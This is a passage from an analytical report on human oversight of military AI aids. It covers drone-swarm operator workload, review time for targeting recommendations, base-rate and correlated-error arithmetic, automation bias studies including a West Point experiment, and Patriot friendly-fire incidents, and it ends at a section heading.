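The 3.2 per cent figure is rough. The team could not measure visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job, because an eye tracker did not fit with the headset. They instead used average values from a model of someone supervising a single drone. The noise meter, which fed into the estimates of mental effort, malfunctioned on every shift, and the team replaced its bad readings with random values from a plausible range. The study also had only two commanders. Both had helped to develop the system and used it for several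 hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how an ordinary soldier would manage.

The exercise is better evidence of how one person can direct so many vehicles. A commander could order a search of a building without choosing the drones. Software then picked suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and swapped places when a battery ran low. Such an order takes the commander about as long for ten drones as for two. In the capacity formula, each group counts as one vehicle, so six groups of 20 drones may need little more attention than six single drones. The team also did much of the thinking before each shift by writing a mission plan, whose stages the commander then started one by one.

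This advantage disappears when individual vehicles need attention. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software assigned real and simulated drones to the same tasks. The commander had to select only simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the people in the launch area. Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles added to their workload. Moving a ground robot into exactly the right position was also slow. At times the network fell at least half a minute behind, so the display showed the whole swarm in the wrong place.

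Smaller studies have had similar results. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three drones relatively manageable and more than six harder. One reason is that drones can get in each other's way, and the number of pairs that might conflict grows quickly, from three pairs with three drones to 15 with six and 4,950 with 100. Grouping the drones into teams let the software handle some of these conflicts, and participants managed the behaviour of each team instead of each drone.

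A figure such as "15 drones per operator" means little without a description of what the operator had to do. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concludes that one experienced operator could efficiently supervise up to 15 drones, but this was for monitoring their technical health. The researchers ran another study on managing missions and cameras.

How many systems one person can handle also depends on who else is helping. One person can direct a large swarm, but so far it has taken a crew to keep one running. In Adams and colleagues' exercise, other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and passed messages to the commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles: commander, operator, swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission and left direct control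 of the swarm to the operator.

### When the number changes

Most experiments give each person a fixed number of vehicles, but in a war that number will change as some crash and others arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested the effects of such changes. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of swarms of 4 to 24 coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

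When the swarm grew or shrank by only two drones, accuracy hardly changed. But people tended to report a higher workload after a small decrease than when the swarm had been at the smaller size all along, as though they were still recovering from the harder clip. With changes of eight drones or more, this after-effect disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. The differences were modest, and the researchers admit that software could usually spot a missing drone. A real operator's harder job is deciding how to respond. If the pattern holds for that job, an operator who takes over eight drones from a colleague may do worse at first than someone who has had the same total from the start.

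A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed wingmen must also fly an aircraft. To take an invented figure, suppose flying takes 40 per cent of the pilot's time. Staying below 70 per cent busy would then leave about 30 seconds out of every 105 for the drones, enough for two of the 15-second interactions in the earlier example. The German mock-up of four drones per pilot does not show whether a pilot could manage more, because nobody flew missions with it. However, the pilots' comments on it fit the evidence from swarms. According to Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, the pilots wanted to change plans at a high level, for instance by adjusting the acceptable risk, and leave the details to the software.

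### How long a person has to check a recommendation

The same arithmetic applies to software that recommends targets, because a person must review each recommendation before approving it. If a cell of 20 people, like the 18th Airborne Corps's, had to review 1,000 recommendations an hour to meet the Army leaders' goal, each person would get 50, or one every 72 seconds. This is only an illustration, since it combines a goal with a headcount from a different setting, and probably not everyone in the cell would be reviewing targets.

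Reviewers would have 72 seconds for each recommendation only if they did nothing else. If they spent only 70 per cent of their time reviewing, they would have about 50 seconds. That may be enough to see whether a picture shows a missile launcher or a crane, but probably not to search another database and compare old satellite images. Reviewers would have had to do both to discover that the site in Minab had become a school.

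Reviewers can spend more time on some recommendations than others. Twenty reviewers have 1,200 minutes between them in an hour. If they spent 30 seconds on each of 950 easy cases, they would have more than 14 minutes for each of the other 50. This is a good argument for letting software sort the list, but sorting works only if the difficult cases look difficult. The Minab site had a clear label in the main database, so it could easily have been sorted into the 950 easy cases.

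The best-known report of very short checks concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call. One anonymous source told the magazines of normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. At that speed, one reviewer could check about 180 targets an hour. The magazines also reported that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. Checking that a target is male would not catch most of these errors.

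The Israeli military denied the account in April 2024. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that it did not use AI to identify people as terrorists, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the system produced and how carefully people checked it. The 20-second figure is one person's description of their own work, and showing whether it was typical would require the military's records of who checked what and for how long. Amoroso and colleagues call the use of these systems "alleged", but they argue that the practice described breaks the laws of war.

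They also distinguish between two reasons for a lack of time. Sometimes the threat sets the deadline, as with a nuclear missile that may arrive less than 30 minutes after launch. AI might detect the launch sooner, but they point out that people would need time to check whether it was right. If the AI saved one minute and the check took two, the decision-makers would have one minute less than before.

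In other cases superiors create the time pressure. The magazines' sources said that automation had raised the number of targets produced from 50 a year to 100 a day, and one complained that superiors judged staff by how many they produced. A Patriot crew cannot slow down an incoming missile, but a commander with too many recommendations can approve fewer or assign more reviewers. Some real targets will get away as a result.

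## How errors and false alarms add up across several aids

Suppose an air defence crew follows 1,000 tracks in one night, and ten of them are hostile. The crew has an aid that flags 95 per cent of hostile tracks and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The aid classifies 95 per cent of all the tracks correctly, but most of the tracks it flags are harmless.

This happens because harmless tracks are so common. Of the ten hostile tracks, the aid flags 9.5 on average and misses 0.5. Of the 990 harmless ones, it flags 49.5. The crew therefore gets 59 warnings, and about 16 per cent of them are right:

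share of warnings that are right = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

The result depends on the base rate, the share of all tracks that are hostile. Here it is 1 per cent. If half the tracks were hostile, 95 per cent of the same aid's warnings would be right.

Real base rates in air defence can be much lower than 1 per cent. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory panel that counted 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to stop in the first 30 days of the 2003 war in Iraq. An aid with the error rates above would have raised about 2,050 false warnings and eight or nine true ones, so only 0.4 per cent of its warnings would have been right. The comparison is rough, because no single battery saw every flight and most aircraft look nothing like a ballistic missile on radar. But it shows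 that an aid must make very few mistakes per thousand flights when nearly everything in the sky is friendly.

### Adding a second aid

A crew that gets so many false warnings will want a second opinion, and its value is easy to calculate using odds. Before any warning, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 99. The aid is 19 times as likely to flag a hostile track as a harmless one (95 per cent against 5), so a warning raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16 per cent. If a second aid of equal quality also flags the track, the odds are multiplied by 19 again, to 361 to 99, or about 78 per cent.

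The second multiplication is correct only if the two aids make mistakes independently, meaning that the second aid is no more likely than usual to flag a harmless track when the first has wrongly flagged it.

If the second aid is as good as the first and gives no warning, the odds fall by a factor of 19, back to 1 to 99. The chance that the track is hostile is then 1 per cent, the same as before either aid assessed it. An officer who sees a warning from only one of the two aids might wrongly put the chance at 50 per cent.

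| When the crew gets a warning | Hostile tracks flagged, out of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, out of 990 | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One aid flags the track | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Two independent aids both flag it | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| At least one of two independent aids flags it | 9.98 | 96.5 | 9% |
| Two aids both flag it, but the second copies the first | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

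Requiring both aids to agree increases misses, because either one can block a correct warning. For every 10 hostile tracks, the average number missed rises from 0.5 to about 1. But the crew gets 47 fewer false alarms, or 99 fewer for each extra miss.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If every warning led to a launch, acting on one aid alone would be better by Bertuccelli's rough death tolls, because 99 mistaken launches at military aircraft would kill fewer people than one missile that gets through. That could easily reverse if some of the harmless tracks were airliners.

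A crew can check every track that either aid flags, but fire only if both flag it. At a minute per track, checking the 106 or so tracks that at least one aid flags would take nearly two hours, compared with about 12 minutes for the tracks that both flag.

### When two sources are really one

Now suppose the second aid reads the same faulty radar as the first and repeats all its errors. Both flag the same 9.5 hostile tracks and the same 49.5 harmless ones, so the share of correct warnings stays at 16 per cent. But the officer sees the same agreement as if the aids were independent and 78 per cent of their shared warnings were correct.

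Most real pairs of aids probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of each aid's false alarms come from a shared cause, such as the ghost tracks that Patriot batteries can create for each other, and all their other errors are independent. Both aids will flag about 11.5 harmless tracks instead of 2.5, and only 44 per cent of their joint warnings will be right. The shared false alarms remove more than half of the benefit of adding the second aid.

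The officer can't discover this from how often the aids agree. Two independent aids of this quality would agree on about 90 per cent of tracks, since both are usually right. Engineers could instead measure how often both aids are wrong about the same track by running them on recorded tracks of known identity. Independent aids should both flag two or three of the 990 harmless tracks. If they flagged ten or more in common, a shared cause would be the likely explanation.

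Using different kinds of sensor helps, because most radars still work through cloud that blocks a camera's view. Buying from a different company may not help much, because two AI models from separate firms can still have the same weakness if they were trained on similar images.

Sometimes the second source is missing. During the 2003 invasion, a Patriot system classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence and killed the two airmen. According to Brookings, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace and could reach headquarters only through another battery. The IFF check had also failed, either on the jet or in the battery. Of the three sources of information the crew should have had about the aircraft, it had only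 Patriot's own classification.

### Steps that depend on each other

The two aids in the example do the same job. Many military systems connect aids in a chain instead, so that each works on what the previous one produced. To help strike a missile launcher, software might have to detect an object, recognise it as a launcher, fix its position, match it to a weapon and send the order to the right unit. If each of the five steps is right 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

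0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77

If each step in a five-step chain were right 95 per cent of the time, and errors were independent, almost a quarter of attempts would contain at least one error. With ten steps, about 40 per cent would. For a five-step chain to be right 95 per cent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

Shared causes of failure make aids much less useful as checks on each other, but in a chain they do less harm than independent failures. Suppose each of five steps is right 95 per cent of the time. If fog caused every failure and affected all five steps on the same occasions, the whole chain would also be right 95 per cent of the time, because the errors would fall in the same few attempts. Multiplying the success rates of the separate steps assumes that they fail independently, so it can make a chain look less reliable than it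 is.

The calculation also leaves out people who catch mistakes. If someone corrected half the errors at every step, each step would be right 97.5 per cent of the time and the whole chain 88 per cent. But if the software mistook a crane for a launcher at the start, someone who checked only the position, the weapon and the order would find nothing wrong.

### Why a test result may not hold in the field

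All these calculations assume that the 95 per cent figure holds. In practice the figure would come from a test and would apply to the weather, terrain and equipment in that test. CSET warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. It adds that data about war is scarce and that the available sensors or deliberate deception can skew it.

Project Maven ran into this problem early. According to IBTimes UK, its director, Jack Shanahan, said that in a real deployment its algorithms were "flying against a different environment", such as one with more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training videos. He wanted his team to refine the algorithm during the first five days in each new place.

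*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book about the project, describes how the algorithms had more trouble in Ukraine, where they struggled with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training a single algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so the developers could not quickly produce a new one for every change in the weather or kind of wreckage. For use in Ukraine, they cut the number of algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen.

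An enemy can also change conditions by building decoys, hiding real launchers, or bringing equipment that is missing from the training data. Information can go out of date even when the software stays the same. A model that recognised every building in Minab correctly would not have corrected the old database entry that listed a school as a military site.

Even if none of this happens, moving an aid can make its warnings less reliable. Suppose the aid from the example keeps the same error rates but is moved to a quiet sector where only one track in 1,000 is hostile. The share of its warnings that are correct then falls from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent. A test with plenty of targets would not reveal this drop.

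Base rates may also help explain two very different accounts of Maven's first months. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a press report that, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), reviewing Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. The places differ, and the two figures probably measure different things. If an algorithm watches many hours of empty ground, it can correctly label most of the objects that appear and still produce mainly false detections.

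The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts dates from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives a success rate in tests of about 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere. These figures are now out of date, since the developers have had more than two years to improve the models. They were also incomplete, because a single success rate does not separate misses from false alarms. Someone choosing between Maven and an analyst would need to know both error rates for each, and how long each took.

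Newer public figures mostly concern speed. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, while people's ability to cross-check the results was eroding. Its current error rate is not public. If it were as low as 1 per cent, 50 of the 5,000 targets processed each day would still be wrong, and somebody would have to find them among the 4,950 correct ones. Processing a target is not the same as striking it, so this does not mean 50 mistaken strikes.

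High accuracy may not be enough, because a correct detection can still lead to the wrong strike. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but accuracy at finding vehicles does not measure whether the people inside are legitimate targets.

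Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017, although its supporters say better detection saves civilians. He reports that civilian harm rose. The timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase, because more strikes can also kill more civilians. But the increase does not support the claim that the early version made strikes safer.

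### How false alarms and misses affect people

An inaccurate aid can still be useful if its user knows when to ignore it. In a 2007 review of experiments with imperfect aids, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon found that people tended to do worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite the same review for a threshold of around 75 per cent, so the threshold is approximate. They add that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold, even when they would do better to ignore it.

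Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right. The aid in the example scores 95 per cent, far above the 70 per cent threshold, although five out of six of its warnings are false. Laboratory studies often avoid this problem by making real threats common, as in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, where roughly half of the events were real. A procurement officer who buys an aid because its reliability exceeds 70 per cent could still get one that crews learn to ignore.

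The kind of error matters as well as the number. Researchers distinguish between compliance, which is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, an effect known as "cry wolf", while misses reduce reliance because people who know the alarm may miss a problem have to keep checking the raw data.

To compare misses with false alarms, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots hold a cursor on a target with a joystick, a stand-in for flying, while a small display showed other aircraft. An alert warned of any aircraft it predicted would come within three miles. The simplest version of the alert was right in 60 of 80 cases in each experiment. Its errors were ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

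With more false alarms, the pilots were less ready to comply, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the flying task. One explanation is that they could trust there was no conflict when no alarm sounded, and so keep their eyes on the cursor. Responding more slowly may also have helped their judgment, because it is easier to see whether two aircraft will come too close once they are nearer each other. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that misses are the worse error and that designers are justified in accepting more false alarms. The first experiment had only 12 pilots, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

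There is still a limit to how many false alarms are acceptable. In the second experiment, 42 of 58 alerts were right, or 72 per cent. If an aid with the same error rates judged the 1,000 tracks in the example, it would give about 465 false alarms and nine correct alerts, so only 2 per cent of its alerts would be right. Robert Sorkin and David Woods showed in 1985 that a person and an aid together may do better than the person alone only when false alarms are relatively rare.

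Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from earlier studies and found that people cross-checked an aid more when it performed worse. They were more likely to follow alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were correct, and they relied more on silence when silence was more often correct. This link between accuracy and reliance looked stronger for silence than for alarms, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08).

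In a further experiment, Schuler gave 125 people a threat-detection task alongside a tracking task. The participants adapted separately to the two kinds of error, using feedback after each trial. A crew at war rarely gets such feedback. It may never learn whether a track that disappeared was hostile, and it can't learn from a threat that no sensor detects until that threat attacks. With several aids, the crew would also have to work out which one had made the error.

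The absence of an alert is especially hard to judge because it is nearly always correct. In the example, the aid gives no alert for 941 tracks, and on average only 0.5 of those are hostile. A crew that checked every track without an alert would have to check almost 1,900 to find one threat. Not checking is reasonable, but it leaves the crew with no protection when the aid misses something.

### The drone that struck Port Shuaiba

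A miss of this kind killed six American soldiers on 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began. No alarm sounded before an Iranian drone hit their command post at Port Shuaiba, a commercial port in Kuwait. The strike also wounded more than 30 others. The Army's heavily redacted investigation found that the drone "had not been detected by radar or other defensive measures", according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, an ABC News account.

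The alarms had worked earlier, first sending troops to the bunkers at ten the previous evening and sounding for a third time at seven in the morning. According to *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times, loudspeakers gave the "all clear" at about 9.38. Soldiers took off their helmets and went back to work, and the drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. Some had heard a strange sound for roughly ten seconds before it hit.

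It isn't clear from the press accounts what information the all-clear was based on. It may have been correct about whatever set off the seven o'clock alarm. But once the soldiers had left the bunkers, they depended on the next alarm, which never came.

The published parts of the investigation also do not settle why nothing detected the drone. An unnamed source told the Washington Post that "none of the sensors picked it up," according to Anews' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). The same account describes a jet-powered Shahed that dived vertically onto the building. An unnamed US official also told the Associated Press that the drone was a jet-powered Shahed, according to The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6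 servicemen* adds that US forces in the region use overlapping ground sensors and satellites, and more commonly met a slower, propeller-driven version.

If those accounts are right, a shared cause is plausible, since an unfamiliar drone or an unusual flight path could defeat several sensors at once. But the sensors could also have missed the same drone independently. Three independent sensors that each miss 5 per cent of drones would all miss the same one about once in 8,000 times. The Army says Iran launched thousands of drones, so this might have happened once by chance.

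The port may also have had few sensors covering it. The Army's report claims that all US bases in Kuwait had "layered" defences against missiles and drones, but one soldier told the investigators that he knew of no air defence there. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only US air defence support was a Patriot system near another base, which was poorly suited to shooting down drones. If the soldier was right, the troops had very little protection to begin with, rather than several aids that happened to fail together, and the main mistake was to put a headquarters there.

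A similar uncertainty followed the drone attack that killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan, in January 2024. At first officials suggested that the defenders had mistaken the drone for an American one returning at about the same time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reports that the military's initial assessment was instead that the drone had probably gone undetected because it flew low. Better identification would have helped only if the defenders had seen the drone and mistaken it for an American one. If it flew too low to be seen, a second ground radar at the same site might not have helped either, because the drone would probably have been below that radar's view too.

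## Relying on an aid too much, too little, or because of another aid

The soldiers at Port Shuaiba went back to work because loudspeakers had given the all-clear and no new alarm sounded. Their warning system failed, but this alone does not show that they trusted it too much, since they may have had no better information.

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a Patriot officer fires at a friendly jet because the console shows it in red. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, as may happen when a ship's bridge officer stops looking out of the window because the collision alarm is quiet.

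Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which people reject automated advice that is correct or better than the alternative. For example, the crew of USS Vincennes overrode correct data before shooting down an airliner.

A single bad outcome does not prove that a crew relied on an aid too much or too little. A crew that follows an aid with a 99 per cent success rate will occasionally make an error as a result, and a crew that ignores a very poor aid will occasionally miss a correct warning. Before calling either a bias, an investigator has to know how accurate the aid was in those conditions and what else the crew could have checked.

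It is easier to judge that people relied on an aid too much when they dismissed plenty of other evidence. Kahn and colleagues describe a British case in which errors in the Post Office's accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches. The software's users found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters had turned to theft than that the figures were wrong.

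### Why a good record weakens checking

People have little reason to check an aid that is nearly always right. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low.

Suppose an analyst receives 1,000 recommendations from an aid that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Knowing this, the analyst checks 90 per cent of them and misses about 10 of the 100 errors. Another aid also makes 1,000 recommendations but is wrong only 1 per cent of the time. The analyst, who has seen few errors from it, checks only 10 per cent and misses about nine of the ten errors, almost as many as with the less accurate aid.

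These figures are invented, and they assume that every check finds the error. Checking less may also be sensible, because skipping 800 checks gives the analyst time for other work. The danger is that commanders may still rely on a person to catch the rare mistake after that person has good reason to stop checking.

Boredom adds to the problem. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that it is hard and stressful to stay alert for hours while nothing unusual happens, and that it is unrealistic to expect this of people who monitor automated systems. In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could be vigilant at the right time when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

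In that minute, the crew has to recover its situation awareness, working out what each track is and why the software has labelled it that way, before it can decide whether to step in. People who have only been monitoring a system are slower to do this than people who have been operating it.

People can rely too much on an aid even when they know the risk. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tested Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to pay attention. In an email that Kahn and colleagues quote in their 2024 paper, he admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls".

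### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues (2026) tested how 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, responded to advice from an AI. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. These 702 came from Horowitz and Kahn's (2024) survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, carried out in 2022.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, based on the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds of 10 or 7 seconds each. The first five of these were easier, and participants could see enough to work out the answer. In the harder five, a feature was completely hidden.

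In most rounds, participants received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. In the others, they received no advice and could not revise. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst and whether it was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing.

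Kahn and colleagues measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could have checked those answers themselves. They counted switching to match wrong advice as automation bias, and not switching to match right advice as algorithm aversion.

| Result | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to match wrong AI advice, as a share of all selected trials | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
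| Did not switch to match right AI advice, as a share of all selected trials | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate the influence of wrong advice, because the AI was right in many of the selected trials. Kahn and colleagues separately analysed the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and views of AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap, although the cadets' result is based on only 20 errors.

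The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest that they counted nearly every easy trial with AI advice. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI. For the public, this gives an expected total of:

702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560 trials

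The actual total was 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the actual total was 516. If the totals include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant, someone who was right from the start and kept their answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

In that case, the true rates of algorithm aversion are lower than 44 and 45 per cent. The two groups may differ more than these figures show, because the cadets were probably right more often at the first attempt. It would also be unsafe to conclude, as Kahn and colleagues do, that people were much more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice.

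The finding about wrong advice is more convincing. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets probably gave more right first answers, so they had more chances to be misled, but they still switched less often.

### Why were the cadets harder to mislead?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Cadets learn about military technology and AI, and they scored higher on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, averaging 0.41 against 0.25. However, people with higher scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice, as they should have been if knowing about AI were the main protection.

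The cadets were also much better at the task. The public averaged 52 per cent even in the practice rounds, which had no time limit, and guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50 per cent. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The adjusted analysis accounted for practice scores and still showed a gap between the groups, so skill at the task is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

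The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets all attended one American academy and 72 per cent were men, while the public sample covered nine countries and was 43 per cent men. The course director contacted 529 cadets, and only 236 completed the survey, in return for a small course bonus.

The three years between the surveys are a further problem. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft by its wings does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is convincing, but the second is less convincing because AI became far more familiar between 2022 and 2025, and people who have seen an AI make mistakes may be quicker to doubt one. Testing cadets and civilians in the same month would remove this problem.

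In the larger 2022 survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are more overconfident than those who know more. Cadets would have more relevant knowledge than most people their age. But the comparison with the cadets found no clear effect of AI background, perhaps because everyone in it was young and had been to university.

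Cadets also paid more attention to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. It made almost no difference whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The young public sample responded about equally to all the advisers.

Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. Preferring a tested adviser to an untested one is sensible, but the experimenters made the advice right or wrong at random, so a well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other. Since there were two possible answers and right and wrong advice were equally common, someone who ignored the advice would have lost nothing. The experiment shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, but it can't show whether their trust would come to match an aid's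 actual accuracy over weeks of use.

### From one aid to a working console

Participants in the experiment had one adviser and no other work. They answered before they saw any advice, which gave them a view of their own to defend. On a Patriot console, the software has usually coloured the track before the officer forms an opinion.

Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment was closer to real operations in this respect, and the software's recommendations drew people's attention away from drones that needed help. An officer who resists a wrong recommendation when it is the only thing on the screen might therefore still neglect something else because of the software.

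The West Point study did not test errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. It also does not show how serving officers would behave. They have more experience than cadets, but may also have spent years using a system that nearly always worked.

### The Tornado

The two Patriot shootings of 2003 show what over-reliance can look like in war. Late on 22 March, a Patriot crew shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning from a mission over Iraq and had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives the most detailed public account of what the crew knew.

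The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading at them. They sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

Patriot had classified the jet partly by its flight path. The programmed criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and specific to the threat from Iraq. It also found that Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed if the crew had waited. But crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

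Identification friend or foe (IFF) failed on both sides. The Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for flying without it. The Patriot battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but if the Tornado's whole IFF had lost power, it could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

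The missing reply also affected the classification. Patriot treated the lack of an IFF response as one sign of a hostile missile, and the inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the mistake. The symbol on the screen was therefore partly a result of the missing reply, but the crew may have thought the two were separate reasons to fire.

The battery was also missing communications equipment, which limited the crew's picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise the jet as a friendly one with a broken IFF. The missing equipment may also explain why the battery had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. US Central Command's investigation found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

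### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again, so units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

In April, electromagnetic interference created a false track that Patriot labelled as a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's 2017 account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters prepared for an engagement by telling the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Hawley writes that the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

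The interceptor was a PAC-3, a missile that uses its own seeker to find a target in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile in the air, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The standby procedure was supposed to give people more control, but under it an order to prepare led to a launch.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different account of the official finding, in which operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. Hawley's earlier writing also describes the F/A-18 as misclassified. The difference affects which remedy would have worked, because a valid IFF reply might have corrected the misclassification of a real aircraft, but a false track would have had no aircraft at its position to send one.

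Either way, the agreement among three crews may have come from a single mistake, if they shared the same interference or the same track.

### Two of eleven engagements

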